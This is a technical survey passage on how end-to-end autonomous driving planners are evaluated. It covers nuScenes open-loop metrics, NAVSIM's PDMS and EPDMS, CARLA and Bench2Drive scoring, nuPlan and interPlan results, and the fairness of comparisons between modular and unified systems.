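The choice of convention can also change how models rank. *WAM-Flow*, which describes a driving VLA of that name, lists collision rates under both conventions for five models. AutoVLA has the highest rate of the five under ST-P3's convention (0.20%) but ties for second lowest under UniAD's (0.31%). A table that mixes the two conventions therefore can't be used to compare models, and a reader often can't tell which one a paper used.

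*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes other faults in the collision rate. Existing code assumed that the car's heading never changed, so it missed some collisions on bends and reported others that did not happen. It could also count a path that hit something at one of its six steps as only a sixth of a collision. Even with these faults corrected, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is only about five of the 5,119 usable samples in the paper's test, and some of those five may be half a second apart in the same drive.

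### Scoring well without seeing the road

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested AD-MLP, a small network that received only data about the car itself, such as its speed and recent path, and no camera or lidar data. AD-MLP's average displacement error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used cameras or lidar.

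Li, Yu and colleagues thought the recent path gave AD-MLP an unfair advantage, because a human driver had produced it. They removed it to make Ego-MLP, which kept the ego status (the car's current speed, acceleration and turning) and the navigation command. They scored Ego-MLP, UniAD and VAD with the same code, and also measured how often each model's planned paths crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Crossed road edge (%) |
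|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Speed only | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

UniAD and VAD matched the blind network only when they also received the ego status. When the team replaced all of VAD's camera images with blanks, its object detection failed completely, but the average error of its planned paths rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Setting its ego status input to show a stationary car raised the error to 6.16 metres.

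The main reason is the same shortcut that causes the copycat problem, since the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. The car's motion may also reflect what the human driver saw. If the driver has already begun to brake for the pedestrian, a blind network can continue the braking without detecting the pedestrian.

The easy scenes can even make a better planner look worse. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera planner to also recognise the road layout, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. But its overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89% because it did worse on the straight stretches that make up 87% of the test.

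Reporting only collisions can also make a change look like a safety improvement when it increases another danger. In this test, UniAD's final hand-written step, which moves the path away from predicted obstacles, cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of paths that crossed the edge of the road from 1.72% to 7.83%.

These results show that the usual nuScenes scores can't be used to tell UniAD from a blind network, though UniAD may still drive better. Those scores are therefore weak evidence of safety, whether in older papers or in BEV-VLM's more recent record of no collisions. Comparisons between older models need particular care because some received the ego status indirectly. UniAD's official version, for example, had it in the top-down grid, and removing it raised the average error from 0.66 to 1.03 metres.

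Displacement error is more useful on harder scenes. *DriveE2E* (2025), which reconstructs real traffic in a simulator, reports that AD-MLP had the largest displacement error of the five models it tested and successfully completed only 1% of its closed-loop drives. *DriveE2E* takes this as a partial defence of open-loop tests. That seems fair, although displacement error may still be unable to rank two good planners even if it can expose a blind one like AD-MLP.

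### Seven models on German streets

A newer dataset, KITScenes, shows that the problem isn't confined to nuScenes. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) recorded its 11.8 hours of driving in Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen for *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*. They then tested seven published models on 483 samples from the dataset, without training them on any of it. Where they tested several versions of a model, the table gives the best-scoring one.

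| Model | Training data | Speed and acceleration given directly | Average error (m) | Error at intersections (m) | Paths without a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | nuScenes | No | 2.32 | 1.85 | 89.2 |
| DMAD | nuScenes | No | 2.28 | 1.88 | 87.6 |
| SSR | nuScenes | No | 2.27 | 2.31 | 87.8 |
| Epona | nuPlan | No | 1.83 | 1.61 | 95.7 |
| TransFuser | NAVSIM | Yes | 0.95 | 0.94 | 96.5 |
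| Latent TransFuser | NAVSIM | Yes | 0.94 | 0.95 | 95.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | NAVSIM | Yes | 0.87 | 0.89 | 97.5 |
| Constant velocity | None | Speed only | 1.39 | 1.88 | 87.8 |

Continuing at the current velocity gave a smaller average error than any of the four models that didn't receive speed and acceleration directly. Schwarzkopf and colleagues attribute much of the other three models' lead to those inputs rather than to a better understanding of the scene. That is plausible, but those three also had different training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the data.

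Epona's average displacement error was 0.44 metres larger than that of constant velocity, but it had a collision in about 21 samples, compared with 59 for constant velocity. Choosing between them by displacement error would therefore favour the one that collides nearly three times as often.

### Rolling the path forward in NAVSIM

The NAVSIM benchmark keeps the real sensor data but scores what would happen if the car followed the plan. The model receives a recorded moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. Software then drives a simulated car along that path in a top-down reconstruction of the scene, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024) calls this a non-reactive simulation because the other road users don't respond to the car and the model gets no new images to help it correct its plan.

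The NAVSIM team also removed the easy scenes, meaning every scene in which driving at constant velocity scored above 80 out of 100. That method scored 79 on the unfiltered recordings and scores 20.6 on the remaining 12,000 test scenes. On those same scenes, a network that receives the car's own motion status but no sensor data scores 65.6, well below TransFuser's 84.0.

The score for each scene is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

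$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
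- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with exact information about the scene.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever less than about 0.9 seconds from hitting another vehicle, assuming that it holds its speed and direction. Otherwise it is 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

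Suppose the car is following another vehicle towards a bend. One path keeps a safe gap and covers 80% of the possible distance, so it scores

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{5(0.8) + 5(1) + 2(1)}{12} = 0.917.$$

A second path covers the full distance but gets within 5 metres of the vehicle ahead while closing at 7 metres per second. That leaves 0.7 seconds, so TTC is 0 and the score is

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{5(1) + 5(0) + 2(1)}{12} = 0.583.$$

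A third path cuts the bend and puts one wheel on the sidewalk. Its DAC is 0, so its whole score is 0, however smooth the rest of the path is.

A car that stays safely stopped when it should move scores 0.583, the same as the tailgating car. These failures require opposite corrections, so an assessor needs the separate terms as well as the total.

The NAVSIM paper tested whether PDMS predicts closed-loop results by running 151 planners through 396 scenes in the nuPlan simulator. For every type of planner, PDMS matched the closed-loop scores more closely than a distance-based score did. This is good evidence for preferring PDMS to displacement error. But the planners received exact object positions, so the experiment didn't test how well PDMS ranks models that have to detect objects in camera images.

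*NAVSIM* warns that a high PDMS doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving, because small errors can't build up in its test. The model also plans only once, so the score can't measure how quickly it would react if the pedestrian were completely hidden at first and stepped out two seconds later. In that case, the score would depend on whether the plan happened to include slowing down.

### What a point is worth in late 2026

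Scores on NAVSIM have reached the level of the human reference, which is the score for the path the recorded driver took. *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports 94.95 for its planner, iDriveVLA, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. DriveZero's best camera model scores 95.3. FlowR2A, by Li and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, scores 92.8, and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports 90.7. The table gives the terms as percentages and omits comfort, which is 100 or very close to it in every row.

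| Planner | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind network with ego status | 93.0 | 77.3 | 83.6 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| TransFuser | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| FlowR2A | 98.8 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| DrivoR | 99.0 | 98.9 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| iDriveVLA | 98.9 | 99.3 | 96.4 | 92.9 | 94.95 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

iDriveVLA beats the human drivers only on progress. An NC of 98.9% over 12,000 scenes means that it caused a collision in at least 130 of them, while the human drivers caused none. The human drivers lose points almost entirely because they covered less ground than PDM-Closed would have, which may simply have been good judgement.

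However, the human drivers' perfect safety record is partly a result of how the scenes were selected. The NAVSIM team removed scenes in which the human's path scored below 80, mainly to exclude faulty labels. Any path with a collision, a departure from the road or too small a time margin scores at most 58.3, so this filter removed every such human path. The human score therefore doesn't measure how often people crash, and a model that exceeds it isn't necessarily a safer driver.

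A one-point gain in PDMS could mean that the planner no longer fails completely in about 120 of the 12,000 scenes, or that the car covers 2.4 percentage points more of the possible distance in every scene with no change in safety. Most of iDriveVLA's 1.3-point gain over DrivoR came from progress, and its NC and TTC scores were slightly lower than DrivoR's.

A one-point lead can also be due to chance. The NAVSIM team trained TransFuser three times from different random starting weights, and the runs scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, a standard deviation of 0.56. If two planners each vary by that much, the difference between single training runs has a standard deviation of about $0.56 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.8$ points, so a one-point lead is only 1.3 standard deviations. Newer planners may vary less, but showing this requires several training runs of each.

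### Good paths that planners don't choose

Many recent planners generate dozens of paths and then choose one. FlowR2A scores 90.0 when it generates a single path and 92.8 when it chooses from 60. A study by He and colleagues found that DrivoR, which generates 64 paths per scene, chose paths that averaged 93.67, while the best path in each set averaged 99.21. In some scenes, DrivoR chose a path that scored zero although the set included a safe one that differed only slightly in curve or sideways position.

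Generating more paths makes it harder for the planner to choose the best one. Suppose the planner has an independent 2% chance of scoring each inferior path above the best one. It would choose the best path with probability $0.98^{19} = 68\%$ among 20 paths, but only $0.98^{63} = 28\%$ among 64. He et al. prove a more general version of this result. In practice, many of the other paths are almost as good as the best, so most wrong choices make little difference.

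The 5.5-point gap overstates what a better selector could gain, because the benchmark picks the best path using the recorded future, which a planner doesn't have while driving. For example, if two paths look equally safe until a cyclist swerves, the recording shows which was better, but a planner could only have guessed. Some of the gap is still avoidable, since iDriveVLA recovers part of it using DrivoR's generator.

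iDriveVLA adds a network that predicts the risk of a collision or of leaving the road and removes the worst paths. A VLM then adjusts how much each criterion counts in the scene. With only NAVSIM's training data, the safety check raised the score from 93.7 to 93.9, further training of the path generator raised it to 94.2, and the VLM raised it to 94.4. The last step added 0.2 points, less than the variation between TransFuser's training runs, and took about two-thirds of the computing time. The published 94.95 also depended on another 134,000 simulated training examples.

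### The extended score and a second look

PDMS ignores traffic lights, among other things. The second version of NAVSIM therefore uses an Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS):

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}.$$

DDC penalises driving in the wrong direction, and TLC is 0 if the car disobeys a traffic signal. LK penalises staying too far from the centre of the lane, except at intersections. HC checks that the plan follows comfortably from the car's recent motion, and EC checks that consecutive plans don't differ abruptly.

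The extended score also drops a penalty when the human driver did the same thing, as *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains. If the human crossed into the oncoming lane to pass the stopped van, the model isn't penalized for crossing too. This prevents many false alarms, but it would also remove the penalty for copying a human who ran a red light. The benchmark's code for this rule has since been corrected, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

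iDriveVLA's EPDMS of 87.4, calculated with the old code, is the highest in He and colleagues' comparison. But its TLC is only 96.8%, whereas every other planner in the table scores at least 99.6%, including the blind network, which can't see traffic lights at all. The blind network's result suggests that few scenes test obedience to signals, or that the car's own braking gives the answer away. iDriveVLA learned to choose paths that raise PDMS, which gives no credit for stopping at a red light, and this may explain its low score.

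Pseudo-simulation gives the model a second look at the road. The model first plans from the real images, and the simulator works out where the car would end up. The model then plans again from synthetic images showing the scene from other positions, which the benchmark's developers generated in advance by reconstructing the recorded drives. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a way to approximate closed-loop testing at large scale. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) gives the combined score as

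$$S = S_1 \sum_j w_j\, S_2^{\,j},$$

where $S_1$ is the first plan's EPDMS, $S_2^{\,j}$ is the EPDMS from the $j$-th synthetic view, and the weight $w_j$ is larger for views closer to where the first plan ended. Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and leaves the car a little too near the kerb. If the closer view has a weight of 0.7 and a score of 0.5, and the other has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 0.95, the total is $0.9 \times (0.35 + 0.285) = 0.57$. A model that can't steer away from the kerb therefore loses points that the first stage alone would have given it.

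This is an improvement, but two plans are still far fewer than the hundreds a car makes in a minute. Many published EPDMS figures, including iDriveVLA's, use only the first stage on the ordinary test scenes. Papers report the two-stage score on a separate, harder set called navhard, so readers have to check which set a figure refers to.

### Asking people which path is better

Waymo's benchmark for end-to-end driving uses human judgement instead of a formula. For each scene, people rate several alternative paths on a scale up to 10. The Rater Feedback Score gives a model's path the rating of the closest alternative, reduced as the path moves away from it. In the pedestrian scene, raters might give 9 to slowing behind the van, 8 to moving over early and 3 to carrying on. Displacement error would give a worse score to whichever of the two good paths the recorded driver didn't take.

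The score can also reflect things that are hard to put in a formula, such as leaving a nervous pedestrian extra room. But the raters judge how a path looks, without simulating what would happen if the car followed it. Published scores are also close, with NoRD, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and Poutine all between 7.7 and 8.0, so small differences in how strictly people rate could matter. The ratings are also expensive to collect. Qwen-Drive-1.0 had only 479 rated scenes to use as training rewards, which may be why it improved much more on those scenes than on others.

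## Testing in closed-loop simulation against modular planners

Closed-loop simulators can show whether a model would recover after drifting towards the kerb for several seconds, which a score based on one or two plans can't. They could also give the most direct comparison of unified and modular designs, since both can drive the same routes without endangering anyone. But most published comparisons give one side an advantage, and very few include a complete modular system that has to detect pedestrians with its own sensors.

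### What the main simulators leave out

| Test | Source of the scenes | What the model receives | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Hand-built towns in CARLA | Simulated sensor data | Realistic images and unfamiliar towns |
| nuPlan | Recorded drives | Exact object positions and an HD map | Perception |
| AlpaSim | Reconstructions of recorded drives | Rendered camera images | Large detours and traffic that reacts |
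| HUGSIM | Reconstructions of recorded drives | Rendered camera images | The path actually driven, in its official score |
| NeuroNCAP | Constructed near-crashes | Rendered camera images | Ordinary driving |

Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes it as fully closed-loop because the other traffic reacts to the car. Models usually train in the same towns where they are tested, which is why *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) calls Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) write that existing tests typically reuse scenarios from training, whereas their benchmark has 17 new kinds of scenario.

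nuPlan turns 1,300 hours of real driving into 15-second simulations. In the non-reactive version, other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive version, other vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. *Mosaic* (2026) explains that a serious failure, such as an at-fault collision, reduces the score for the whole scenario to zero, while progress, comfort and similar measures form a weighted average. The planner never has to detect anything, so the pedestrian is on its list even if no camera could have picked them out.

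AlpaSim does test perception. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), it redraws the camera images from the car's new position at every step, and uses a separate ground surface and map to check for collisions and departures from the road. The images are accurate only near the recorded path. AlpaSim therefore keeps the car within 4 metres of that path on either side, according to *Argus* (2026), which leaves room for about one lane change but not for a different turning. In AlpaSim's 2026 challenge, other road users repeat their recorded movements, the same weakness as in RAD's simulator.

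*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) points out a less obvious weakness in HUGSIM's official score, which rates the plan the model proposes at each step, not the path the car then drives. If a model's plans alternate between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, each plan might be safe, but the car follows only the start of each one and could drive straight into the obstacle. *Argus* distinguishes the official score from a "realized" score, which rates the path driven.

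NeuroNCAP tests only emergencies, so a model that often brakes hard unnecessarily might score well on it and still be dangerous in ordinary traffic.

### The CARLA driving score

CARLA's public leaderboard combines progress and infractions in a single driving score. For route $i$, it is

$$R_i \times P_i, \qquad P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the penalty factor for that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores

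$$100 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 42.$$

The leaderboard then averages the scores over all routes.

A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route gets a driving score of 50, the same as a car that drives half the route faultlessly and then stops for good. An assessor can't tell these cars apart by their driving scores, although the first is far more dangerous. On nuPlan, the car that hit the pedestrian would score zero.

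Multiplying the penalties also rewarded stopping early. In March 2025, CARLA changed the formula because teams had learned to end a run at the most profitable moment. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. The route that scored 42 now scores $100/2.1 = 47.6$.

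The table shows the effect on a bad driver that hits another vehicle once in every fifth of the route.

| Route completed | Vehicles hit | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

This driver got its best score under the old formula by stopping after 40% of the route. Under the new formula, continuing always raises its score, which removes the incentive to stop but also lets a car gain points while it keeps hitting things. The CARLA team advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

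Bench2Drive uses CARLA's driving score without the penalty for driving too slowly and reports speed relative to nearby traffic separately (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Its success rate counts only routes with a perfect driving score of 100.

### What a fair comparison requires

A unified model and a modular system should have the same sensors and maps. Neither should receive privileged input unless the other does too. Both should drive the same routes several times, since a small difference in timing can determine whether a crash happens.

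Repeated runs matter more than most papers acknowledge. If a model succeeds on 70% of 220 routes, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{220}} = 3.1 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 4.4 points. SimLingo had a Bench2Drive driving score of 85.07 in the comparison with RT-VLA and 87.68 when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran the released version again. Many papers claim progress on the strength of smaller differences than that.

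The software around a model can also distort a comparison. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides a model's planned steering and steers towards the next point on the route, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this behaviour off on ten development routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely moved, from 52.37 to 52.49. A blind program that drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points scored 48.57 under the default settings, so those settings hardly separated it from the two models.

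The route points were also in the wrong places. The next point was typically about 5 metres ahead in the training data, but 65 metres ahead when UniAD was evaluated. With the distances corrected as well, UniAD scored 26.06 and VAD 59.32. Older Bench2Drive results for UniAD therefore reflect the controller at least as much as the model.

The rules of CARLA's leaderboard meet several of the conditions. Every team may use up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars. A separate track also gives every entrant an HD map. CARLA bans teams that use privileged information.

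### The rule-based planner that won in 2023

The best-known comparison of rules with learning took place on nuPlan. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested learned planners against a rule-based one they had built, called PDM-Closed. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule more than twenty years old, which sets a car's acceleration as

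$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ a safety margin. An engineer chooses the maximum acceleration $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. For example, let $a$ be 1 metre per second squared, $\delta$ be 4 and the margin be 20 metres, with the car travelling at 10 metres per second and a target of 15. The car accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared if the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away, and brakes at 0.98 metres per second squared if it is 15 metres away.

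PDM-Closed runs this rule with five target speeds (from 20% to 100% of the speed limit) and three sideways positions (the centre of the lane and a metre to either side), which gives 15 candidate paths. The planner assumes that other road users will keep their present speed and direction, simulates each path for four seconds, scores it for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best. If even the best path leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

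The table shows the scores on 1,118 scenarios. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds.

| Planner | Method | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
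| IDM | Rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned later waypoints | 92 | 93 | 84 |

Even plain IDM drove better than every learned planner. Across the first six rows, the correlation between the open-loop score and the reactive closed-loop score is about −0.92, so planners that predicted human paths better tended to drive worse. PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score, used only the centre line of its lane and the car's recent motion. In one closed-loop scenario, it extrapolated its small errors and left the road.

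PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence that open-loop accuracy can be irrelevant to driving. It uses PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and lets a network adjust only the later waypoints. Because nuPlan's controller steers by the first two seconds, PDM-Hybrid and PDM-Closed drive identically, but PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score is twice as high. When the team let the network adjust the early waypoints too, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the reactive driving score fell to 58. A preliminary version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

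Some of PDM-Closed's lead came from the test's scoring and choice of scenarios. The planner chooses paths with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own, whereas the learned planners were trained to imitate human drivers. The scenarios were also easy enough that PDM-Closed did well without being able to change lanes, and a version that didn't predict what other road users would do still scored 86, well above PlanCNN's 72.

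The result showed that imitation learning, as practised in 2023, produced weaker planners than a good set of rules when perception was perfect. It did not show that modular systems drive better than unified ones, because all the planners received exact object positions and an HD map, and none had to interpret an image.

### What has changed since 2023

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first looked for hard cases in nuPlan. They found 51 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60, but 28 of these low scores were due to faults in the test. In 20 scenarios, the simulator had started the car off the road or too close to an obstacle, or had made an object appear suddenly in its path. In the other eight, the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, such as by running a red light.

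The team then built interPlan by adding obstacles, traffic and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has eight types of scenario, with ten scenarios of each type: construction sites, accidents, jaywalkers, squeezing past a parked vehicle, overtaking one through the oncoming lane, and changing lanes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero.

PDM-Closed fell from 92 on nuPlan to 42 on interPlan, still the highest score of any existing planner. It scored 74 at squeezing past parked vehicles, 48 with jaywalkers, 18 at construction sites, 9 at overtaking and 0 at accidents. In the lane-change scenarios it scored 62 without ever reaching the right lane, because the score also rewards safety and comfort. A version of IDM that can change lanes completed about half of the required changes but avoided collisions only 80% of the time. Neither is an acceptable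 driver, and the overall scores don't distinguish PDM-Closed's failure to change lanes from the IDM version's collisions.

Planners trained with reinforcement learning have since outscored rule-based planners on ordinary nuPlan scenes. For tests in reactive traffic, *TerraZero* (2026) lists scores of 92.13 for the rule-based PDM-Closed, 92.96 for the best hybrid of rules and learning, and 93.8 for Gigaflow, a policy trained by driving among copies of itself. TerraZero's own policy, trained in a similar way, scores higher than all three. The teacher model in *DriveZero* averages about 93 over a wider set of nuPlan tests, whether or not it was trained against copies of itself. Imitation learning has improved much less in reactive traffic, where Flow Planner scores 83.31.

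The top planners have very small leads. Gigaflow beats PDM-Closed by 1.7 points, and Hallgarten and colleagues traced 28 scenarios, or 2.5% of the test, to faults in the simulation. Some of the gap may reflect how the planners handle those faults.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the traffic in nuPlan's reactive version with more realistic vehicles, and scores fell for rule-based planners and for a hybrid that relied on rules. The paper attributes this to such planners exploiting the simple behaviour of the original traffic.

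Better rules have raised interPlan scores more than one might expect. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that can change lanes and relax its rules when it gets stuck. It nearly doubled the previous best rule-based score, and it reached 74 when combined with a planner that reasons in language. Learned planners have improved too. *G2DP* (2026) gives interPlan scores of 52.90 for Diffusion Planner and 61.82 for Flow Planner, both higher than PDM-Closed's.

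These learned planners still struggle with jaywalkers, the interPlan scenario closest to the pedestrian behind the van. Diffusion Planner scores 26.20 and Flow Planner 43.57, whereas plain IDM scored 66 in the original interPlan tests. With only ten scenarios, the gap may be partly chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher overall score means safer behaviour around people.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable even on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues report that BIRDriver's interPlan score of 55.29 is 38.8% higher than Diffusion Planner's, which implies that Diffusion Planner scored about 40. *G2DP* reports a score of 52.90 for Diffusion Planner. The 13-point difference is larger than most of the improvements these papers report.

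### Rule-based experts in CARLA

CARLA has its own leading rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, which has access to the exact state of the simulation. It is mainly used to produce training data. Renz and colleagues used it to generate SimLingo's driving examples, and *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* attributes part of another model's doubled success rate to the quality of PDM-Lite's driving. Comparing such models with PDM-Lite therefore partly measures how well they learned to imitate it.

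In tests by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues on all 220 Bench2Drive routes, PDM-Lite had a driving score of 96.59. The best unified model was TFv6, a recent version of TransFuser, which scored 94.47. CaRL, a reinforcement-learning policy, scored 81.82, even though its privileged input gave it the advantage of exact information.

TFv6 succeeded on 85.9% of routes, which is impressive for a model that has to detect everything with its sensors. PDM-Lite succeeded on 91.2%. The 5.3-point gap is about 1.8 times its standard error, so chance could account for some of it. The more important limitation is that the research teams that build these models are familiar with CARLA's towns and staged dangers.

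The next table shows recent results for individual failures where developers have published them. Bench2Drive's speed figure compares the car with nearby traffic.

| System | Design | Test | Collisions | Other infractions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Rules, privileged input | Bench2Drive | Not separated (8.8% of routes failed) | Not separated | 251% of traffic speed |
| TFv6 | Unified | Bench2Drive | Not separated (14.1% failed) | Not separated | 207% of traffic speed |
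| SimLingo | Unified, with language | Bench2Drive | Not separated (28.8% failed) | Not separated | 226% of traffic speed |
| SparseDriveV2 | Unified | Bench2Drive | Not separated (30.0% failed) | Not separated | 212% of traffic speed |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | Unified, with language | AlpaSim | At-fault close encounters in 11% of scenarios | Left the road in 12% | 48% |
| UniAD with BEVLM's encoder | Unified | NeuroNCAP | 47% of scenarios | Not scored | Not scored |

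The rows from different tests can't be ranked against one another. Even within Bench2Drive, a reader can't tell whether SimLingo's failures were mostly crashes, run red lights or unfinished routes. Developers record these events to calculate the score, so they could easily publish them.

Bench2Drive's comfort measure is not useful either. It divides each route into one-second pieces, and errors in its units and sampling rate make it mark almost all real driving as uncomfortable, while a stationary car always passes. *Comfortably Stuck* reports a correlation of 0.97 across eight models between the comfort score and the time spent standing still. UniAD and VAD had the best comfort scores and the lowest driving scores, and each stood still for almost half the time.

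The two models that use language were at opposite ends of the scale for comfort per metre driven, with ORION scoring 75.98 and SimLingo 25.86. Language itself is therefore unlikely to determine how smooth the ride is.

### Tests against complete modular systems

PDM-Lite and PDM-Closed cover only the planning part of a modular system. A complete system must also detect pedestrians, estimate their speed and control the car, and few tests include one.

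Researchers have compared modular and learned driving systems in closed-loop simulation since at least 2017. That year, *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator of the same name, tested three systems on the same kinds of navigation task: a modular pipeline that used cameras for perception and rules for planning, a network trained by imitation learning, and a network trained by reinforcement learning. None of the three resembles a current system closely enough for the results to settle how foundation models compare with modular planners.

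The closest to a fair modern comparison comes from the track of CARLA's first leaderboard that supplied HD maps, where all entrants competed under the same rules and could use the same map. *Integrating Modular Pipelines with End-to-End Learning* describes CaRINA, a complete modular system that came third on that track with a driving score of 41.56, behind two learned models that scored 61.17 and 59.85. CaRINA completed more of its routes than either of them, 86% compared with 82% and 83%, so its lower score must have come from infractions.

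The second leaderboard has longer routes and many more dangerous situations, and early scores on it were very low for both modular and unified systems. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a modular system called Kyber-E2E won the map track in 2023. CaRINA came a close second with a driving score of 1.14 and completed 3.65% of the route distance. Renz and colleagues note that TransFuser, a unified model, scored 66.32 on the first leaderboard but 0.58 on the second without retraining.

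Unified models then overtook modular ones. SimLingo won the 2024 challenge, and *ETA* (2025) reports that modular and hybrid entries trail end-to-end ones on the second leaderboard. It also reports that few teams had entered and all scored very low, so the ranking is weak evidence that end-to-end designs are better in general.

Autoware and Apollo, the best-known open modular systems, hardly appear in these comparisons. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested both in hundreds of critical situations, such as crossing a junction in front of an approaching vehicle, but included no end-to-end model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) ran similar tests on TransFuser and three other end-to-end models, without Autoware or Apollo. No published test appears to have run a driving VLA and a complete Autoware system on the same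 routes with the same sensors.

The table sets the main comparisons against the conditions for fairness.

| Comparison | Same sensors | Same maps | No one-sided privileged input | Same routes | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed and learned planners on nuPlan and interPlan | No sensors used | Yes | Yes | Yes | No spread reported |
| PDM-Lite and unified models on Bench2Drive | No | No | No | Yes | No spread reported |
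| CaRINA and learned models on CARLA's map track | Same limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No spread reported |
| Autoware or Apollo and end-to-end models | Not matched | Not matched | Not matched | No | Five runs per case for the end-to-end models |

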